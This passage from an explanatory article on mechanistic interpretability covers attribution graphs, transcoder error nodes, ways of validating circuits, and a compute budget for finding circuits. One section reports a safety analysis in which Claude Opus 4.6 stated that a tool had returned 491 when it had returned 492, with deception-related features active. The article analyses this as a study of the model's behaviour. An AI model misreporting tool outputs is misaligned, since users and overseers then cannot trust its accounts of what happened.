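Because the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original model, Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, calculate the transcoder's error at each layer and token, and add it back as an error node. For example, if an MLP output were 5.0 and the features supplied 4.2, the error node would supply 0.8. They also hold the attention patterns and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values from the original run.

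The corrected copy is built to give exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match is not evidence that the two work in the same way.

An attribution graph shows how the corrected copy reaches its answer. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the error nodes and the likely output tokens. The weight of an edge is the activation of its source multiplied by the strength of the connection. Suppose a feature receives 2.0 × 0.6 = 1.2 from one feature, 1.0 × (−0.3) = −0.3 from another and 0.4 from an error node. Its total input is 1.3. Researchers can trace the first two contributions further back, but not the third, because an error node has no inputs.

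A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%. Researchers then manually group features with related meanings.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Haiku. In one example, Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas and answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

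They then tested this account in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the Texas features matter, because the original model gave the specific new answer that the graph predicted.

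Some interventions are weaker tests. Lindsey and colleagues push features to a negative multiple of their normal activation, a larger change than removing them. Ameisen and colleagues typically try the intervention at several layers and use the one with the largest effect. The procedure also holds activations before the chosen layer at the values the graph predicts, so those activations automatically match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer.

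Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they disturbed both the original model and the corrected copy, the changes one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the mismatch grew considerably over later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones.

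Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say even those capture only a small part of what the model does. The estimate measures usefulness rather than accuracy, since a graph can be correct but too complicated to understand. But in some failures, the method clearly missed the computation. When a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why Haiku refused.

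### How these errors differ from those of attribution patching

Much of the error in attribution patching on heads comes from curvature. In an attribution graph, the contributions to a feature's input add up exactly, so individual edges don't have this error. The main risk is that the replacement model doesn't work like the original. Averaging gradients over more points would not reduce this risk, because the result would still describe the replacement model.

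Error nodes show how much the transcoder failed to reconstruct, but not whether it reached the right output through the wrong computation. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates this problem in a toy logic model with a known circuit. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this replacement.

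Ameisen and colleagues saw shorter paths in real models too. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. Shorter graphs are easier to read, and some of the missing steps only strengthen a signal already present, but others may be part of the mechanism. The bias toward short paths removes intermediate steps rather than adding them, so it is unlikely to have created the Texas step in the Dallas example. It might help explain the direct path from Dallas to Austin, which could be a real shortcut or a longer chain that the transcoder has compressed.

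Holding the attention patterns fixed causes a different kind of error. The graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following "(b)". It did not show how Haiku identified B as the correct answer. The researchers had to investigate by hand to find three "correct answer" features that affected the choice.

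The older approach found more of the mechanism on this kind of task, since Lieberum and colleagues identified the heads in Chinchilla that select the right letter. Attribution patching can also estimate effects on attention by scoring queries and keys, but it often underestimates these effects when attention is saturated.

### Replications on open models

Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, Qwen3-4B and GPT-2. They report reproducing many of the original findings in a joint account that opens with an essay by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. The graphs generally made sense, but the behaviours were simpler than those in Haiku, and in many cases error nodes blocked the trace. These results show that other groups can use the method on several model families, but they can't confirm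 the particular circuits that Anthropic found in Haiku.

One replication problem concerns addition. Other researchers have found evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The attribution graphs instead show separate "lookup table" features for different combinations of inputs. A transcoder can apparently reproduce a model's answers while splitting the structure that produces them into separate features.

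Training the replacement model to match the original's outputs more closely doesn't necessarily help either. For GPT-2, extra training reduced the KL divergence between the two models' outputs from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score, which measures how much of the graph's influence passes through features rather than error nodes, fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

Cross-layer transcoders also need much more compute and memory as models get deeper, because they use a separate matrix for every pair of layers in which one can write to the other. A 12-layer model has 78 such pairs, counting each layer with itself, while an 80-layer model has 3,240. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides single-layer transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer ones only for the models with 270 million and 1 billion. Outside researchers can therefore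 trace circuits in the 27-billion-parameter model with single-layer transcoders, which tend to leave more unexplained. On one example prompt from Ameisen and colleagues, the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with single-layer ones.

Memory limits what researchers can trace even in smaller models. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a study of Llama-2-7B-chat whose graphs covered only the first six of 32 layers. A later attempt to train transcoders for every layer needed a different sparsity setting, because with the one that worked from the seventh layer onwards, 99.29% of the features in the first layer never activated. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses graphs from Gemma-2-2B to predict whether generated code is correct, limits each graph to 8,192 features and skips prompts longer than 550 characters,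 which excludes many real programming requests.

### Newer Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes a safety assessment that used circuit tracing. In one test, a software tool returned 492 as the answer to a maths problem, but the model reported that the tool had returned 491, which was the correct answer. Features related to deception were active, so Anthropic wanted to know whether the model had intended to mislead the user.

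The attribution graph for this response was built from a crosscoder, which learns features from several layers together. Unlike the Haiku graphs, it also showed where the model was attending. It contained two competing routes:

- Attention to the tool's result promoted 492.
- Attention back to the question promoted 491, which the model had already worked out before calling the tool.

The second route was stronger. Anthropic concluded that the model had substituted its own answer without intending to deceive, although the model seemed to recognise afterwards that its report was misleading.

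Anthropic supported the claim about later recognition in two other ways. Another model, trained to describe Opus 4.6's activations in words, described the response as deceptive. When Anthropic had Opus 4.6 write the user's next message, it wrote one that expressed doubt that the tool had really returned 491. Neither check tests the two routes in the graph, and Anthropic reports no intervention on them. A direct test would have been to suppress the feature for the earlier answer and check whether the model then reported 492. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the Texas step in Haiku, where Lindsey and colleagues changed the features and the answer changed as predicted.

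*White-Box Interpretability* describes a simpler analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model. The analysis extracts features from one middle layer and uses gradients to identify the important ones. This can show which concepts affected a response but not how they connect, so it doesn't produce a circuit.

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Claude or Chinchilla, because neither Anthropic nor DeepMind has released the weights. They can inspect the graphs that Anthropic publishes but can't run new interventions or try another discovery method on the same model. But CodeLlama-13B's weights are public, and Bhaskar and colleagues have released their code and data, so anyone with enough GPUs could rerun Edge Pruning on it and compare the circuit with one from EAP-IG.

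## How can a circuit be checked when the true answer is unknown?

Researchers don't know the true circuits in CodeLlama-13B or Chinchilla 70B, so they can't score a discovered circuit by its overlap with the true one. They can still ablate everything outside the circuit, ablate the circuit, compare both results with those for random circuits, and repeat the tests on new prompts. These checks can expose a bad circuit, but they can't show that a circuit is the only one that would pass. Some newer methods offer mathematical guarantees, but these either apply only to small vision models or cover a circuit's stability rather than its faithfulness.

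The checks also need validation. Gupta and colleagues point out that a valid check has to distinguish true circuits from false ones, and that nobody can confirm it does so on a model whose true circuits are unknown. Trust in a check therefore depends partly on how it performs on planted circuits.

### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Removing a circuit from the full model can reveal that the circuit omits a redundant head, which a faithfulness test can't, because the behaviour survives the removal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers often call a set of components "the mechanism" after showing only that patching them changes the output. Testing both the circuit alone and the model without it helps to support that stronger claim.

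Several circuits can pass the tests for both sufficiency and necessity. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes a toy network in which multiple subcircuits had perfect scores on both. Two further tests, which instead patched everything outside the subcircuit, favoured one set of nodes, but versions of that subcircuit with different edges still tied on all four tests. Conversely, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that strict necessity and sufficiency are hard to achieve when a model has redundant pathways.

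These tests all check which components matter. Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of what the components do. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For example, if S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the repeated name, replacing their output with their output on another sentence with the names in the same order should not change performance. If performance falls, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

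### Random controls

Removing almost any group of important components damages a model, so researchers need to know how much damage to expect by chance. In an invented example, a proposed circuit has three heads in layer 0 and one in layer 9, and removing it lowers accuracy by 60 points.

- *Size-matched control:* removing four random heads from anywhere in the model lowers accuracy by 5 points on average, so the circuit looks very important.
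- *Layer-matched control:* removing three random heads from layer 0 and one from layer 9 lowers it by 52 points on average. Most of the damage therefore comes from disturbing layer 0.

The number of random sets also limits how small the p-value can be. If the circuit does more damage than all n random sets, the p-value is at best 1/(n + 1). That is 0.09 for ten sets, the number Xu used for most groups of heads in Pythia and OLMo, and 0.01 for 100.

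For circuits made of edges, random connected paths are a fairer control than randomly selected edges. A small random selection of edges will rarely form a path from the input to the output, so almost any connected circuit would outperform it.

Random controls also help to interpret the overlap between circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) studied one task in one model, varying the ablation, metric, prompts and other choices among options used in published work. Circuits of a given size had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the choice of components was not arbitrary. But the circuits' behaviour agreed hardly more than by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015.

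### Hypothesis tests on six published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned these ideas into statistical tests. Three of the tests are strict, and a circuit passes them if the data do not reject the null hypothesis:

- *Equivalence.* The null hypothesis is that the circuit outscores the full model on about half of the prompts (between 40% and 60%).
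- *Independence.* The null hypothesis is that, once the circuit is gone, the scores of the remaining model are unrelated to those of the full model.
- *Minimality.* The null hypothesis for each edge is that removing it matters more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant edges. To get irrelevant edges for comparison, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and remove one of the new edges.

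The other two tests compare the circuit with random ones, and here the circuit passes if the data reject the null hypothesis:

- *Sufficiency.* The null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits.
- *Partial necessity.* The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit does more harm than removing a random one in at most 90% of cases.

Shi and colleagues draw each random circuit by taking random walks from the token embeddings to the logits and combining the paths until they have enough edges. They use 100 random circuits and a significance level of 0.05, so the circuit being tested has to beat at least 96 of them.

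The table shows the results of the strict tests. The last column gives the share of prompts on which the circuit outscored the full model.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Circuit ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass | – |
| Induction, two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Greater-than, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |
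| Docstring, four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Unclear | 10% |

The two planted circuits pass every test, as they should. Neither GPT-2 Small circuit passes any strict test, although researchers have used both as answer keys. Shi and colleagues list the docstring circuit as passing minimality in their main results, but they report in their appendix that fewer than half of the circuit's edges were distinguishable from irrelevant ones.

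A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be useful. The test counts how often the circuit falls short but not by how much, so a circuit that was always 0.01 logits below the model would fail. Passing can also mean little, because the test rarely rejects equivalence when the sample is small. By the test's formula, a circuit that outscored the model on 5 of 20 prompts would pass, while one that did so on 25 of 100 would fail. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their strict tests miss a real difference.

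The results against random circuits are better, since the IOI and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. But this test is easier to pass than it sounds, because if a task needs 20 particular edges, a random 90% of the edges will include all of them only about 12% of the time.

Removing any of the four circuits found in trained models did more harm than removing random edges from outside it. When the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, the docstring circuit no longer passed this test. With counterfactual ablation, removing the IOI or greater-than circuit did more harm than removing the entire model. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

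They also found that removing about half of the greater-than circuit's edges, or a fifth of the IOI circuit's, reduced faithfulness only slightly. A researcher with a new circuit can run the same check by removing its edges in order, starting with the least important.

### Correcting estimates with a few exact measurements

Exact patching gives a component's individual effect without any reference circuit, so a sample of exact measurements can show how far the gradient estimates are off. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, also use the sample to improve the estimates they did not check. For a single prompt, their method, Guided-AP, works as follows:

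1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching, and sort the components into eight equal groups by the size of the estimate.
2. Patch a few components from each group exactly, and record the error of each estimate.
3. Add the median error to every estimate that has not been checked.
4. Spend the remaining measurements on the components with the largest estimates, and use the exact values for those.

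Suppose the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90 (invented figures). The median, 0.03, is a suitable correction for most components. The mean, 0.20, would make most estimates worse because one outlier inflates it.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MLP neurons in three layers of each model, with 256 exact measurements per layer. The baseline used the same running time to check only the largest estimates. Guided-AP reduced the average error by a further 17–26% in Gemma-2-9B, 11–24% in Qwen3-14B and 14–18% in Qwen3-32B, where 256 is only 1% of a layer's neurons. In Gemma, both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so Guided-AP mostly improved the estimates of the many smaller ones.

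The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from only the largest estimates, the error rose in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on IOI in Gemma.

A correction can carry over between prompts of the same task, but not reliably. For attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, corrections learned from errors on earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on factual completion by 75–79%, without any measurements on the new prompts. The same procedure raised the error on IOI in Qwen2.5 by 52%. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether corrections transfer between models. Each correction is learned for a particular head, so it isn't obvious how to apply it to a model with different heads.

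### Certified stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, guarantee that small changes to the dataset will not change the circuit. Their procedure can use any discovery method:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p, and run the discovery method on what remains.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times, and count how often each component appears in the circuit.
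3. Include a component if it appears with a probability above a threshold τ, such as 0.95, and exclude it if it is absent with a probability above τ. Otherwise, leave it undecided and keep it out of the circuit.

An edge that appeared in 990 runs would be in, and one that appeared in 600 would be undecided. Anani and colleagues prove, with 99.9% confidence, that each firm decision stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

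r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. The paper's main vision experiments use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which makes the fraction 1.17, so the guarantee covers a single changed example. The paper reports guarantees for up to 59 changes, but by this formula each run would then have to delete about 99% of the examples.

The proof establishes stability but not faithfulness, so a discovery method that returned the same arbitrary edges for every dataset would be fully certified. Anani and colleagues therefore measured accuracy separately. With EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit needed 12.9% of the edges, still more than 4,000, to reach 100% accuracy, while the ordinary circuit needed 30%.

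The 1,000 runs take only about 2.4 times as long as one, because the procedure stores the results of the forward and backward passes and reuses them. ACDC could not reuse its passes as easily, because each of its tests depends on earlier deletions. Anani and colleagues tested the method on only one language model, GPT-2 Small, and on three image classifiers. They expect it to work on larger models but have not tried it.

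### Proofs of faithfulness in small vision models

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something closer to faithfulness. An ordinary search tests a circuit on a finite set of inputs. They use a neural network verifier, software that calculates bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs, to establish two properties:

- *Input robustness.* For every input in a region around the chosen examples, the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's.
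- *Patching robustness.* On the chosen examples, the output stays within δ when the components outside the circuit take their values from any input in the region.

The table compares ordinary circuits with those that have a proof of input robustness. An ordinary search took less than a second.

| Model | Components | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
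| TaxiNet, aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB, traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, everyday objects | 72 filters | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

Every circuit from the proof-based search was robust and only slightly larger than the one from the ordinary search. Searching with a guarantee of patching robustness took up to 90 minutes per circuit. But each circuit's guarantee covers only small changes to three images. On CIFAR-10, it ensures that the circuit's logit for the correct class stays within 2.0 of the full model's, so the circuit could still predict a different class.

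Hadad and colleagues also show why it is hard to prove that a circuit is minimal. Take a network that computes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x

where ReLU(x) is x for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Removing any one of the three terms changes the output for positive x, so a search that deletes one component at a time keeps them all. Yet removing the first two together changes nothing. The minimality test of Shi and colleagues has the same weakness, because it removes one edge at a time. Hadad and colleagues prove that one-at-a-time deletion leaves no removable group if adding components can never make a faithful circuit unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores on IOI don't satisfy this condition, since adding a head that opposes the right answer can lower the circuit's score.

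Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models. Language adds another difficulty, because tokens are discrete and a sentence has no obvious equivalent of slightly changing every pixel in an image.

### Triangulation across versions of the input

A circuit may depend on the wording of the prompts used to find it. Long (2025), in *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposes accepting a circuit only if it passes the same tests across versions of the input that keep the relevant meaning, such as translations. The rule has three requirements:

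- *Necessity:* ablating the circuit reduces the behaviour by at least a set amount.
- *Sufficiency:* patching in the circuit's activations from an input with a different meaning shifts the output in the predicted direction.
- *Invariance:* these effects hold in every version, while patching between versions with the same meaning changes little.

The circuit's score is the share of sampled interventions that turn out as predicted. Long sets the pass mark by scoring placebo circuits, which are either random or chosen to detect something irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt. Suppose the pass mark is 0.80 because only 5% of placebos score higher (these figures are invented). A circuit that scores 0.88 overall but 0.60 on German prompts would fail, because it must reach the pass mark in every version.

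If the components differ between languages, a learned map translates activations from one version to another. The map might perform some of the circuit's computation itself, which a control with the map but without the circuit would detect. Zeng and colleagues ran such a control when they moved a Qwen block into Granite.

Long proposes experiments on Gemma, Llama, Mistral and a translation model but reports no results, so nobody knows how many published circuits would pass. Long also notes that several redundant circuits could all satisfy the rule.

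### A worked sequence for an unfamiliar model

In this example, a researcher is looking for a circuit in a new dense transformer with the same size and shape as Llama 3.1 8B, which means 1,024 heads and about 1.6 million edges. The researcher has 300 matched pairs of prompts, 200 for finding the circuit and 100 for testing it. These sample sizes are illustrative. In the table, a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

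| Step | What to run | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the task | Both prompts in all 300 pairs | 600 |
| 2. Score the edges | EAP-IG with five points, 200 pairs | 3,400 |
| 3. Check the estimates | Exact patching of 100 components in both directions, 20 pairs | 4,000 |
| 4. Choose a size | Ten circuit sizes, 50 of the 200 pairs | 500 |
| 5. Test the circuit | Circuit alone and model without it, three kinds of ablation, 100 test pairs | 600 |
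| 6. Compare with chance | 100 random circuits, alone and removed, 100 test pairs | 20,000 |
| 7. Look for backups | All heads, with and without the main ones, 10 pairs | 20,500 |
| 8. Vary the prompts | Steps 1 and 5 on five new versions, 100 pairs each | 4,000 |
| Total | | 53,600 |

Patching every edge exactly on 200 pairs would take 320 million passes, about 6,000 times as many as this procedure. The procedure's first five steps take 17% of its passes, so a circuit that fails early takes little compute to reject. The pass count somewhat understates the compute required, because a pass that ablates individual edges is slower than an ordinary one.

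*Steps 1 and 2.* If the model can't do the task, or the paired prompts have different numbers of tokens, the search should stop there. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt for EAP-IG, but that covers only one gradient. Averaging over five points takes about seven forward and five backward passes. The paper's own method, CircuitLasso, needs only one forward pass because it uses regression to predict later activations from earlier ones. It matched EAP-IG's accuracy on small models with planted circuits, but it never intervenes on the model, so its edges are only candidates. With any of these methods, researchers should resample the prompts and report how much the circuit changes, as Méloux and colleagues advise. With EAP-IG, they can do this without further passes if they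 store the scores for each pair, though an edge with an unstable score may still be necessary.

*Step 3.* Half of the 100 components should come from the top of the ranking and half from the rest, because errors at the top may differ from those elsewhere. Zhang and Wang's reliability score can help the researcher choose which other estimates to check. If low-ranked components have large exact effects, the researcher needs a better estimate before continuing. This step should get a larger share of the budget in a mixture-of-experts model, because gradients miss the effect of switching experts.

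*Steps 4 to 6.* The researcher chooses the smallest circuit that reaches a target fixed in advance, such as 85% of the behaviour, and then evaluates it on the test pairs. The report on the circuit should give a separate score for each kind of ablation, as CircuitKIT does. The same runs show how often the circuit's answer matches the model's on individual prompts, including those the model gets wrong. The random circuits should consist of connected paths and have about as many edges in each layer as the real circuit.

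*Steps 7 and 8.* Heads whose effect grows sharply once the main heads are removed are probably backups, and the researcher can add them to the circuit and repeat step 5. If the circuit fails on a new version of the prompts, the researcher can run the search on that version and test each circuit on the other's prompts. If each circuit fails on the other's prompts, that would suggest the model uses separate mechanisms for the two versions.
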